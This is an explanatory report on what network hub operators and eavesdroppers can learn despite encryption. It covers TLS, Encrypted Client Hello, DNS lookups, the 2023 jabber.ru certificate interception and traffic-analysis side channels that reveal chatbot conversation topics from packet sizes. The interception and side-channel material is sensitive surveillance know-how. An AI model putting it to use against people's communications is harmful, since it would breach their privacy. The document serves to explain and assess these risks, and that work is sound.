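# What the operator of a network hub can observe through encryption and metadata

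## What a hub is and what decides how much it can see

A network hub is an intermediary that handles a large share of a network's traffic, payments or computing. Examples include card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the big cloud providers and telecom carriers. The organisation that runs a hub, its operator, has administrative control of the systems that carry other people's dealings. Encryption limits how much of those dealings the operator can read. It hides far less of the records of who dealt with whom, when and for how much, because the operator usually needs those records to provide the service.

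Network scientists describe a network as nodes (the participants) and links (the connections between them), and a hub is a node with vastly more links than average. Agranat and Gal (2026), in *Hub Power and Hub(uses)*, give the example of Facebook, where an ordinary user has about 350 friends and Taylor Swift has some 80 million followers. Such gaps develop when newcomers keep joining and prefer to link to nodes that already have many links. Payment card networks grow in much the same way. Shops want to accept the card that most buyers carry, and buyers want the card that most shops accept, so the networks that grew large early tend to keep growing.

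### One purchase and the companies it touches

Suppose someone buys shoes on a phone. The phone connects to a nearby cell, and the carrier checks the subscription, gives the phone an internet address and logs a data session. To find the numeric address of the shop's website, the phone sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that looks names up in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). The carrier may run the resolver itself. Goodell (2021) points out in *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* that encrypted lookups keep the carrier from reading the query but let companies such as Google and Cloudflare read it instead, and that these companies gather far more queries than most local carriers could.

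The phone can now contact the shop. Its packets, the small units that carry all internet traffic, leave the carrier's network, perhaps through an internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. They arrive at a content delivery network, a company that answers requests for many websites from servers near the visitors. That company forwards the request to the shop's own software, which very likely runs on machines rented from a cloud provider.

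When the buyer taps "pay", the shop sends the card number, or a payment token that stands in for it, to a payment processor, which handles card payments for merchants. The processor passes the request to the shop's bank or acts on that bank's behalf. The card network then routes the request to the bank that issued the card, and that bank's approval returns by the same route. If the buyer paid with a wallet app, the wallet's provider is also involved. A confirmation then arrives through an email provider, or as a text through the carrier. In total, about ten organisations are involved, and the buyer chose perhaps three of them.

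### Encryption, keys and endpoints

Encryption turns readable text (plaintext) into scrambled text (ciphertext) that only authorized parties can decipher (Knodel, 2023, *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*). In practice, a party is authorized if it has the key, a long secret number. The scrambling method is normally public. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is more than anyone could try.

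The simplest kind of encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data, which suits a company that encrypts its own disks. A phone connecting to a shop's server for the first time shares no key with it. Public-key cryptography gives the shop a pair of mathematically related keys, one to publish and one to keep secret, and lets the two devices agree on a fresh shared key even if others are listening. The phone also has to verify that the published key belongs to the shop. Certificate authorities vouch for that, and Goodell calls them gatekeepers because browsers come with a list of trusted authorities that almost no user ever changes.

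An endpoint is a device or server that holds the keys and so handles the content unencrypted. Which machine that is depends on the service. Cloudflare's *What is end-to-end encryption (E2EE)?* contrasts end-to-end encryption, which runs between two users, with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. TLS runs between a user and a server, and the server has the data in decrypted form. Under a 2021 draft definition from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, encryption is not end-to-end if a service provider decrypts a message anywhere along the way. One therefore needs to know where the keys are to judge a company's claim that its service is "encrypted".

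### Data in transit, at rest and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, distinguishes three states of data. The shoe order is in transit while it crosses the air and the cables, at rest while it is stored in the shop's database, and in use while a program compares the shoe size with the stock. Encrypting data in one state doesn't protect it in the others. Even if the order is encrypted in transit and on disk, the program ordinarily needs it as plaintext in memory to process it. *Confidential computing*, a page by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), identifies this exposure as a remaining risk for organisations that have moved their processing to the cloud. The Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes protection in transit and at rest as common by then, and protection in use as the newer problem.

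Encryption can also have gaps inside a provider's own network. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes, Schneier and colleagues, 2015), an analysis for the Internet Architecture Board, reviews the surveillance methods revealed when Edward Snowden released documents of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. The agency used a program called MUSCULAR to gain access to cables between the data centres of providers such as Google and Yahoo. The traffic on those cables was unencrypted, so the NSA could collect readable user data without breaking any cipher.

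### Content, metadata and the rule that divides them

Content is the substance of a message, file or computation, which in this example is the shoes, the size and the delivery address. Metadata is information about it: who, with whom, when, where, how long and how much. Goodell traces the exposure of metadata to the basic design of the internet. Users expect the network to deliver a packet without telling it the route, so the packet has to carry an address that every carrier along the way can read. According to Barnes and colleagues, network administrators' tools commonly record the source and destination addresses of a flow of packets, the protocol, and the port numbers at each end, which often indicate the kind of service.

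Whether information counts as content or metadata depends on which service is handling it. The shop's name is metadata about the visit, but it is the whole content of the query to the resolver. This matters more for the card payment. The amount, time and merchant are metadata about the purchase, but they are the content of the message to the card network, which can't process the payment without reading them.

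*Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy* (Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood, 2024) describes how encryption changes who can see what in a web session. Without encryption, every router and intermediary on the path can see both the content and the headers that carry the addresses. With TLS, the headers stay visible along the path, but only the client, the server and any intermediary that decrypts the connection can see the content. The same reasoning applies to the other hubs. An operator can read content if it holds the key or is an endpoint, and otherwise sees what it needs to route, bill and secure the service.

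In the bus example, the carrier has no key to decrypt the shop's pages, but it sees which addresses the phone contacts, when, through which cell and with how much data. The resolver receives the shop's name because the query ends there. The content delivery network decrypts the connection and can read the order, including the shoe size. The card network is an endpoint for the payment request, so it reads the amount and the merchant, but it usually receives no list of the items. The cloud provider is harder to classify because it isn't a party to the connection but runs the machine where the connection ends.

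The rule covers only direct reading. Barnes and colleagues distinguish observation, which takes information directly from a communication, from inference, which derives it by analysis. An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a web page may still recognise it by comparing the amount of data sent with the known sizes of the page's parts. Encryption generally prevents observation of content but protects less well against inference, especially by someone who can compare many sessions, as a hub can.

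How much an operator needs to see depends partly on how engineers build the service. Kühlewind and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege, under which each party gets only the minimum information its function requires, and they describe systems that come closer to it than ordinary web services do. In Oblivious HTTP, a relay knows the requester's network address but cannot read the request, and a separate gateway decrypts the request but does not learn the address. This separation lasts only as long as the companies running the relay and the gateway keep their records apart. Goodell doubts that companies always would. He writes that the two companies in a similar scheme for DNS lookups could easily combine what they know, certainly if an authority compelled them.

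### Watching, changing the service, and who does either

An operator can observe passively, by recording what already passes through the service, or actively, by changing the service so that more of the traffic becomes readable. Barnes and colleagues make a similar distinction for outside attackers. A passive attacker copies traffic without altering it, and neither end can notice, while an active attacker modifies, injects or reroutes packets and so risks discovery, for instance when a forged certificate appears in a public log.

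An operator has options that a wiretapper lacks, because it runs the systems and often writes the software. Barnes and colleagues describe how a party to a communication, or an intermediary with access to keys or unencrypted data, can expose that communication to an attacker. It can hand over a long-lived key once. It can supply new keys for each session, which requires continuing contact or a change to the code, such as a weakened random number generator whose output the attacker can predict. Or it can hand over stored content, including messages sent before anyone was listening. When a company says it cannot read something, it usually means the service as it runs today. Some protections depend on whether the company could change the service and whether users would notice.

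The operator is also an organisation, and no single person or program in it necessarily has all of its access. At a card processor, a support agent may see one customer's recent payments and a database administrator may see whole tables, while a fraud-scoring program reads certain fields of every transaction. The barriers between them are mostly permissions, approvals and logs, which the company can change. Any person or program that can use a decryption key can decrypt the data it protects. A program with wide permissions, whether a billing script or an AI system, can therefore see nearly everything the operator can, while one with narrow permissions sees much less.

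Permissions also fail. Barnes and colleagues note that a subverted system can pass keys or content to an attacker without its owner's knowledge, so data can leave a company that never decided to look at it. Snowden, a single contractor, used his own access to expose the programs of an entire agency.

### The panopticon effect

Governments have their own interest in what passes through a hub. The political scientists Farrell and Newman gave the resulting advantage a name in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They call it the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which one or a few people could watch everyone else. States with physical access to a hub, or legal jurisdiction over it, can use that position to obtain the information that passes through. (A companion "chokepoint effect" concerns cutting others off from the hub.)

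Farrell and Newman argue that people under observation cannot easily go elsewhere, because hubs are the crucial intermediaries in otherwise decentralized networks and avoiding them while still communicating is difficult or "even effectively impossible". Leaving is hard because much of a service's value depends on who else uses it, so a rival has to offer something better and also persuade a great many users to move together. SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, served roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. About 300 cables carry 97 percent of the internet traffic between continents. The article's estimate that 70 percent of global web traffic goes through Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia is less reliable, because it rests on a 2016 magazine piece whose headline refers to a whole county,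 not to Amazon.

Farrell and Newman argue against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected several hubs to compete and the imbalances to shrink over time. Farrell and Newman accept that some markets, such as oil, have no single point of control, and that hubs may not last forever, because users will leave once the drawbacks of staying outweigh the benefits. But the concentration they document in finance and on the internet is hard to reconcile with Keohane and Nye's forecast.

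SWIFT is also their best example of the panopticon effect. In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier much like a telephone company and that such requests should go to the banks. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, and SWIFT, which kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, complied.

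Farrell and Newman describe states that have jurisdiction over a hub and domestic laws that let them use it. They note, for example, that European privacy law limits what commercial internet providers may collect or store. They leave open how much a hub can technically read, which matters in the SWIFT case because an operator under subpoena can hand over only what it has or can get. If SWIFT had carried messages that only the banks could decrypt, the Treasury would have learned which bank wrote to which and when, and would have had to ask the banks for the rest.

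Only some of the protections in common use are designed to protect against the operator. Confidential computing is one of them. Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* states the goal as reducing or removing the cloud operator's ability to access a customer's code and data while they are in use. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and the table also lists what each protection is meant to do, which it does not always achieve.

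| Protection | What it covers | Whom it should keep out | Who still has the plain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Data in transit between a client and the server that answers | Carriers and anyone else on the path | The server, and any intermediary that answers for it |
| End-to-end encryption | Messages between users, including copies that wait on the service's servers | The messaging service | The users' devices |
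| Payment tokenization | The card number | Merchants, and thieves who copy merchants' records | The token's issuer (often the card network) and the cardholder's bank |
| Storage encryption | Data at rest | Anyone who takes a disk or copies files without the key | Whoever holds the key, often the cloud provider |
| Confidential computing | Data in use | The cloud provider | The customer's program inside the protected machine |

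## What TLS hides from the network and from the company that answers the connection

TLS hides the content of a web page from the networks that carry it, but not from the server that answers. Until recently, those networks could still read the name of the site. When the phone opens the shoe shop's page, the carrier forwards every packet and learns something different at each step.

### From the lookup to the first encrypted data

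The phone starts with a DNS lookup. An ordinary query is unencrypted, so the carrier can read the shop's name even when another company runs the resolver. With encrypted DNS, such as DNS over HTTPS, the carrier sees only when the phone contacted a resolver, unless the carrier runs that resolver itself.

Next the phone opens a connection to the address that the resolver returned. Most web traffic still uses TCP, a protocol that numbers packets so that the receiver can put them in order and ask for missing ones. The carrier reads both addresses, the port number (443 for encrypted web pages) and the time. A newer protocol, QUIC, saves a round trip by combining connection setup with the TLS handshake. About 20 percent of requests to Cloudflare used QUIC in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a compilation of Cloudflare's data. QUIC encrypts more of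 the data that manages the connection than TCP does, but the addresses stay readable, and anyone on the path can work out the keys that protect QUIC's first packets.

The phone then starts the handshake. In TLS 1.3, the current version, its first message is the ClientHello, which lists the ciphers the phone supports, gives a public value for the key agreement, and names the site in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The server needs the name to choose the right certificate, because one machine often serves many sites at one address. The carrier can read all of this, as well as the public value the server sends in reply.

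Both sides compute the same secret from the two public values by a method called Diffie–Hellman. The oldest form of the method uses a prime number *p* and a base *g* that everyone knows. The phone picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p*, the remainder after division by *p*. The server picks *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both arrive at *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> mod *p*. With *p* = 23 and *g* = 5, a phone that picks 7 sends 17, a server that picks 3 sends 10, and both end up with 14. The carrier sees only 17 and 10. It could find the secret by trying every possibility with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to find it on ordinary computers when the numbers have hundreds of digits. Browsers today mostly use a version of the method built on elliptic curves, which gives the same protection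 with shorter numbers.

Everything after that exchange is encrypted. The server sends its certificate, which ties the shop's name to a public key, and signs the handshake with the matching private key to prove that it is the shop. In TLS 1.2, the previous version, the server sent the certificate in plaintext. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) describes how network filters used to read the site's name from the certificate and switched to the SNI once TLS 1.3 had encrypted it.

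Finally the phone requests the page. The carrier can't see which page it is, or read the shoe size, the password or the cookies. It sees the size, direction and timing of the packets, and may still be able to infer a good deal from them. After an ordinary visit, the carrier knows that the subscriber spent eleven minutes at this shoe shop, but not what the subscriber looked at.

### Encrypting the name

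Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a TLS extension, hides the SNI from the carrier. The IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9849, in March 2026, after about eight years of work. The phone has to name the site before it has agreed on any key with the server, so ECH uses a key published in advance.

The company whose server receives the connection, typically a content delivery network, generates a key pair and publishes the public key in the DNS. The phone gets the key in the same lookup that returns the address. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news service, shows the record for its own domain, dshield.org. The record has a string of about a hundred characters after the label "ech=". The decoded string contains a 32-byte public key and the name cloudflare-ech.com.

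*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), the text of the standard, describes how the phone uses this key. The phone writes a genuine ClientHello message, the inner one, which carries the shop's name. It pads this message so that the length doesn't give the name away, encrypts it, and attaches it to an outer ClientHello that carries harmless values, including a cover name (here cloudflare-ech.com). If the server can decrypt the inner message, the handshake continues with the real site. The server confirms this by hiding eight bytes in its reply that only someone who knows the inner message can recognise, so an observer can't tell from the reply whether ECH was in use.

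If the key is out of date, the server completes the handshake under the cover name and sends fresh keys. The phone then tries again with those keys. It must not retry with the shop's name unencrypted, because an attacker could otherwise make the first attempt fail and read the name in the second.

ECH makes a site indistinguishable only from other sites that use the same provider and key, so it protects better when that group, which the standard calls an anonymity set, is larger. If a provider gave every site its own key, each set would contain only one site, and the carrier could tell the sites apart by the key's identifier, which stays visible.

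The carrier also sees the volume and timing of the traffic and the server's address, which identifies the site if no other site uses it. If the phone doesn't encrypt its DNS query, the carrier can read that too, and encrypting the SNI then achieves very little. Rescorla and colleagues point out that some software checks with the certificate's issuer that the certificate is still valid, and that this request may reveal which site the certificate belongs to.

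### How widely ECH is in use

Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues made the most thorough measurement so far in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, published in 2026 with data from August 2024 to September 2025. They scanned the DNS records of 13.4 million domains and found ECH keys for about 1.1 million of them, or 8.2 percent, in February 2025. Cloudflare accounted for 99.99 percent of these. Its sites share keys in groups that often exceed a million, while some sites that set up ECH on their own had an anonymity set of one and used their own name as the cover name.

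That near-monopoly is partly a product of the method, which finds only keys published in the DNS. *POSTER: Towards a Complete View of Encrypted Client Hello Deployments* tested how servers respond to ECH and found a second large deployment, at Meta, whose servers support ECH without announcing it in the DNS. An ordinary browser that relies on the DNS for its keys would not benefit from Meta's deployment.

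Browser support for ECH is well ahead of server support. Chrome and Firefox support it by default, and Mozilla's usage statistics show that about 21 percent of Firefox clients used it at least once on a typical day in mid-2025. But Firefox made only about 180 million genuine ECH handshakes a day over TCP, compared with more than 60 billion that carried a dummy ECH field. Browsers add the dummy field to ordinary connections so that networks can't block ECH by dropping everything that contains the field.

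Hajda and colleagues also loaded the pages of about 150,000 popular sites that published ECH keys, using Firefox with encrypted DNS and an extension that logged every request. The first connection hid the site's name in 97.3 percent of cases. But a page often sends requests to several names under the same domain, and 8.9 percent of the sites exposed their domain through one of these requests, frequently because "www", "cdn" or "api" addresses had no working ECH. Almost every page (99.7 percent) exposed the name of at least one outside service, such as an advertising tracker. Those names don't directly reveal the site, but Hajda and colleagues leave open whether an observer could recognise a site from the set of trackers it loads.

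Wider deployment of ECH on servers is now possible but will be slow. OpenSSL (2026), whose encryption library most web servers use, announced support for ECH in March 2026. Ristić (2026), in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, expects the new version to take some years to reach ordinary operating systems. He also warns that a network can spot the one fixed cover name Cloudflare uses and drop the connection. Russia does this, according to research that Hajda and colleagues cite, while China and Iran appear to target encrypted DNS instead.

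### The case against hiding the name

Besides censors, operators of school, company and public networks also read the SNI, and they have objected to losing it. Campling and colleagues collect their objections in an Internet-Draft of July 2026, a working document without the status of a standard. Two of the five authors work for Broadcom, which sells network security products.

Schools in some countries have a legal duty to filter what pupils can reach. Many use a network device that reads the SNI and blocks unsuitable sites, which also works for pupils' own phones and laptops. Carriers in many countries must block lists of domains or face penalties. Security teams watch for connections to sites known to distribute malware. All of this becomes harder when ECH hides the name. Another objection in the draft is that people generally choose to use a VPN, whereas a browser update can turn on ECH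 without the owner of the device or the network knowing.

Campling and colleagues argue that hiding site names could make privacy worse. A filter that can't see names may have to decrypt whole connections to learn where they lead. A carrier that can't block a domain may block its address, along with every other site at that address. Such blocking already happens in Spain, where Ristić notes that large parts of Cloudflare's network stop working whenever a football match is on.

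An organisation can solve the problem fairly easily on devices it manages, by switching ECH off or by installing its own certificate and inspecting traffic openly. It can also make its resolver delete the ECH key from DNS answers, so that the browser sends an ordinary ClientHello, as it would to a site without ECH. The objection carries more weight for pupils' own phones and visitors' laptops, but it doesn't justify keeping the SNI readable for everyone, because a state that censors news would see the same field as a school in England. A carrier that runs its customers' resolver can also delete the key, which removes ECH's protection without touching the TLS connection. Only 15 of the 1.1 million ECH records that Hajda and colleagues found had a cryptographic signature that would expose the tampering.

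### The company at the other end

ECH and encrypted DNS hide the site's name from the carrier, but the resolver and the content delivery network still see it. The table shows the effect for a shop behind a content delivery network, assuming the carrier doesn't run the encrypted resolver.

| Observer | Ordinary DNS, no ECH | Encrypted DNS, no ECH | Encrypted DNS and ECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Shop's name (from the query and the SNI), addresses, volume, timing | Shop's name (from the SNI), addresses, volume, timing | The delivery network's address and cover name, volume, timing |
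| Resolver | Shop's name and who asked | Shop's name and who asked | Shop's name and who asked |
| Content delivery network | Everything, including the order | Everything, including the order | Everything, including the order |

ECH gives the delivery network no new information, but it improves the network's relative position because fewer others can see what it sees. Encrypted DNS, by contrast, can shift the lookup to another company, as Goodell noted. Cloudflare is Firefox's default provider of encrypted DNS, so when a Firefox user visits a Cloudflare customer's site, Cloudflare may both receive the lookup and decrypt the visit. The encryption doesn't prevent Cloudflare from linking the two, so whether it does depends on its policies.

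The delivery network can read the order because it terminates the TLS connection. It holds a certificate for the shop's domain, answers the browser as if it were the shop, decrypts the request, and usually opens a second connection to the shop's own machine, called the origin server. Decrypting the traffic lets the company answer from stored copies of pages and filter out attacks, which is mainly what customers pay for. The browser shows the same padlock whether the delivery network or the shop decrypts the traffic.

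Cloudflare is the largest provider of this kind. The ECH measurements give a minimum for its share of the web. In July 2025, 15.6 percent of the responding sites on a list of the million most popular websites published ECH keys, and practically all of those that did use Cloudflare to end the TLS connection. Cloudflare's true share is probably higher, because it switches ECH on by default only for customers on its free plan.

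Rescorla and colleagues describe an alternative called "split mode", in which the provider decrypts only the inner ClientHello, to see where the connection should go, and relays the rest to the shop's own server. The provider then knows the shop's name and the visitor's address but can't read the order. It also can't store pages or inspect requests for attacks, which helps explain why Cloudflare's ordinary service doesn't work this way.

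When someone types a prompt into a chatbot on a website or in an app, TLS protects it from the carrier and from anyone else on the path. The AI company's server is the endpoint, so the company receives the prompt in plaintext, as does any delivery network that terminates TLS on its behalf.

### Recordings and later decryption

A carrier, or anyone with access to its cables, can store encrypted traffic and hope to decrypt it later. In older versions of TLS, browsers could encrypt a session's secret with the server's long-term key and send it to the server. Anyone who later obtained that key, by theft or by court order, could decrypt every such session they had recorded. TLS 1.3 dropped that option. The secret numbers *a* and *b* in the handshake are normally new for each session, and both sides delete them afterwards. The server uses its long-term key only to sign the handshake. This property,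 called forward secrecy, means that a stolen long-term key can't be used to decrypt old recordings.

Forward secrecy does not protect copies that the server keeps after decrypting. ECH keys are used for longer than a single session, so someone who has recorded traffic and later obtains such a key can recover the names of the sites, but not the pages. Providers can shorten the period of traffic that one key exposes by changing keys often.

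The larger worry is that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work back from the public values in a recorded handshake to the secret, even if both sides had deleted it. Cloudflare calls recording traffic now for that purpose "harvest now, decrypt later". The defence is a key exchange based on mathematics that quantum computers are not expected to break. The common form is a hybrid that runs the elliptic-curve exchange alongside a new method, ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

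Browsers have adopted the hybrid quickly. According to Cloudflare, the share of clients that supported it grew from under 3 percent at the start of 2024 to more than 60 percent in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* gives a later figure of 73 percent of browser connections that people initiated. The share of all requests, including those from bots, was lower, at 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32 percent a year earlier. These figures cover only traffic to Cloudflare, which has enabled the new exchange for every site it serves, so they probably overstate adoption across the web as a whole.

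They also cover only the connection between the user and Cloudflare. Only 18 percent of origin servers support post-quantum key exchange, so a phone may have a quantum-resistant connection to Cloudflare while the same order continues to the shop over a link whose encryption a future quantum computer could break. Recording that second link requires access to a different stretch of cable, which is an obstacle for a local carrier but less of one for an intelligence agency.

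Certificates still use older signatures. Replacing them is less urgent because a forged signature is useful only while a connection is being set up, so a quantum computer built in 2035 can't be used to impersonate a shop in 2026. Cloudflare still moved its planned switch to quantum-resistant certificates from about 2029 to 2027, citing faster progress in AI and advice from the NSA. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies had privately told the government of previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. The companies' findings are not public, and US agencies said in a joint statement that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". For now, this is a reason to upgrade sooner but hardly evidence that anyone can read TLS traffic.

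### False certificates and how they come to light

Someone who wants to read TLS traffic without breaking the encryption can try to impersonate the server. They place a machine between the client and the server, which poses as the server to the client and passes the data on to the real server over a second connection. This works only if they have a certificate for the server's name that the client will accept.

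Certificate authorities are supposed to prevent this by issuing certificates only to whoever controls the domain. Most check this automatically, by asking the applicant to place a given piece of data on the web server or in the DNS and then looking for it there. *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, a discussion on the forum of Let's Encrypt, a large free authority, points out that an internet provider or government that controls where the traffic goes can pass this check. A hosting company can pass it for any site on its machines.

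Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible after the fact. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs run by several organisations. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, typically within 24 hours, and the major browsers reject certificates that lack these promises. If a log doesn't include a certificate in time, anyone who checks can prove it, and the log permanently loses its trusted status. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The system doesn't stop a false certificate from working, and it helps only if someone checks the logs.

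The interception of jabber.ru in 2023 shows how much depends on that. Jabber.ru is a Russian chat service, founded in 2000, that uses the open messaging protocol XMPP. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* reports that its administrators had moved it to Germany to avoid surveillance in Russia. It ran on one server at the hosting company Hetzner and two at Linode. On 16 October 2023, an administrator connecting to the service got a message that its certificate had expired, although every certificate on the server was up to date.

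*Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023), written by a pseudonymous researcher who helped with the investigation, reports that the server was sending the right certificate but clients on the main chat port received a different one. The opening messages that reached the server were not the ones the clients had sent. Another port on the same server showed nothing unusual. Investigators found no break-in when they searched the server's logs, programs and memory, so the substitution had to be happening outside the server. At Linode, the affected machines sat behind an extra device that answered connections to the chat port itself and passed all other traffic through.

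The investigators then searched the Certificate Transparency logs and found six Let's Encrypt certificates that jabber.ru's administrators had never requested. The earliest dated from 18 April. Two more came on 18 July, when the Hetzner server lost its network connection for 19 seconds. An outside scanner had recorded one of the false certificates in use at Linode from 21 July. ValdikSS considers about 90 days of interception confirmed and six months possible. The interception covered all connections to the main chat port and gave the interceptor the same powers as a logged-in user: reading contact lists and stored messages, sending new messages, and altering messages in transit.

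The jabber.ru operation ended because whoever ran it failed to replace one certificate in time. By then the evidence had been public for six months. An automatic alert for new certificates would have exposed the operation in April, but jabber.ru didn't have one.

ValdikSS believes that German authorities ordered the interception and that the two hosting companies had to set it up. The technical evidence suggests that the interception took place on the companies' networks, so an ordinary hacker is unlikely to be responsible, but nobody has confirmed an order. Neither the companies nor the German government had answered The Record's questions when it published.

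The domain's owner could have prevented the false certificates from being issued by publishing a stricter DNS record, one that allows only a single account at a single authority to obtain certificates. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, an analysis by the engineer who wrote the standard for such records, concludes that one would have stopped this attack. The record needs a cryptographic signature, because an interceptor could otherwise alter it on its way to the authority. Authorities now also check domains from several points on the internet. That helps against someone who has diverted traffic in one region, but it would have done little here, since every path to the server ended in the hosting company's network.

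According to the same analysis, more careful attackers are less likely to be caught. Browsers insist on logged certificates, but most other programs don't, probably including most XMPP clients, and the industry's rules at the time allowed authorities to issue certificates without logging them. An attacker could also intercept only selected users. Participants in the Let's Encrypt discussion replied that using an unlogged certificate is risky, because a single program that checks can expose it. One of them conceded that this would not have protected jabber.ru's users, whose software didn't check. On present evidence, Certificate Transparency strongly deters large-scale interception of web browser traffic, but only weakly deters targeted interception of other software.

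Some jabber.ru users had added end-to-end encryption on top of TLS. The interceptor could read their messages only by substituting its own keys for theirs, so those who had compared keys with their contacts were safe. ValdikSS advised the others to look for unfamiliar keys in their accounts.

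## What the size and timing of encrypted traffic reveal

Traffic analysis means inferring what people are doing from the size, timing and direction of their encrypted packets. It can reveal which page someone opened on an ordinary website. It can also reveal the subject of a conversation with an AI chatbot, and sometimes part of the wording. But the published accuracy figures are higher than an observer could achieve on the traffic of a whole network.

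### How traffic analysis works

Traffic analysis starts with a traffic trace, a list of the packets in one visit or conversation. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as a sequence of triples (*t*, *s*, *d*), which give each packet's time since the first packet, its size, and its direction. A visit to the shoe shop might begin (0.00 s, 600 bytes, out), (0.04 s, 1,400 bytes, in), (0.04 s, 1,400 bytes, in). For every visitor, a product page with twelve large photographs produces a much longer run of incoming packets than the page about returns.

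To recognise pages from their traces, an observer first visits the shop many times as an ordinary customer, records the traces and labels each one with the page that produced it. Software then reduces each trace to features, numbers such as the total bytes received, the longest pause and the typical size of a burst (a run of packets in one direction). A program called a classifier uses these labelled examples to find combinations of features that distinguish the pages. When it gets a stranger's trace, it computes the same features and picks the page that fits best. Some newer classifiers learn directly from the sequence of packets.

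Researchers have used this method to identify websites since at least 2002, and call it website fingerprinting. It works in the laboratory even against Tor, a network that relays encrypted traffic through several machines to hide who is visiting which sites. It could also let a carrier identify sites whose names ECH hides. But Pouryousef and colleagues note that later studies, which used actual traffic and changing network conditions, found that the method may not perform as well outside the laboratory. Sites change after the observer has recorded them, and people load several pages at once.

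A classifier's accuracy also depends on whether the test is closed-world or open-world. In a closed-world test, every trace belongs to one of the classes the classifier trained on. In an open-world test, which matches the situation a carrier always faces, some traces belong to none of those classes, and the classifier has to recognise them as such.

### Why a chatbot's answer leaks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A long answer can take many seconds, so most services stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The carrier then sees a long series of small packets, whereas a web page would arrive in a few large bursts.

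TLS hides the letters of each token but not how many there are. The ciphers in common use add a fixed number of bytes to whatever they encrypt, so a longer token makes a longer packet. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NETECHO* that DeepSeek's web chatbot wrapped every token in 102 bytes of fixed data, which an observer can subtract to find the token's length. DeepSeek's model splits the legal term "severability" into "sever" and "ability", so the observer would learn that a token of five letters came before one of seven. Many pairs of words fit those two lengths, but far fewer sensible answers fit a sequence of several hundred lengths.

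Timing also reveals information, because some servers save time by predicting several tokens ahead and then checking them all at once. Predictable passages therefore arrive in larger groups than surprising ones, and an observer can see this pattern even when the lengths are hidden. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel, a term that also covers patterns of memory access in cloud machines.

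### Picking out one topic

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft measured how well an observer could detect a single sensitive topic across 28 language models. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version to each model 100 times, adding spaces in random places so that the provider couldn't reuse a stored answer. For comparison, they asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data to check that the classifier had learned more than particular wordings.

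Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier finds. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. McDonald and Bar Or summarise this trade-off in one score, the area under the precision–recall curve, which in this test would be 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes alone were enough in most cases. For the most resistant model, one of Amazon's, the score was still 71%.

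Target conversations were almost as common as background ones in this test, but they are far rarer in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a network with 10,000 background conversations for every target. For the same 17 models, they projected a precision of 100% at a recall of 20%, which means an observer would miss four out of five conversations about money laundering but raise no false alarms.

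### Rare topics and false alarms

That projection depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, the share of background conversations that set off an alarm. If *p* is the share of all conversations that concern the topic, TPR is the true-positive rate (the same as recall) and FPR is the false-positive rate, then

precision = TPR·*p* / (TPR·*p* + FPR·(1 − *p*)).

If a carrier handles a million conversations and 100 of them concern the topic (*p* = 1 in 10,000), a classifier that finds 95% of those 100 will find 95 conversations.

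| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

If the conversations it looks for are very rare, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be wrong in more than 99% of its alarms. It would still be of some use as a filter, since it would reduce a million conversations to about 10,000 that someone could examine in another way.

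The Whisper Leak test is too small to show which row of the table applies. Its projected figures imply that the classifier was tested on about 2,340 background conversations. Even if it raised no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 780, which would make precision about 1.5% at 20% recall. A single false alarm would have lowered the projected precision from 100% to 4.5%. Confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.001% would take around 300,000 background conversations without a false alarm.

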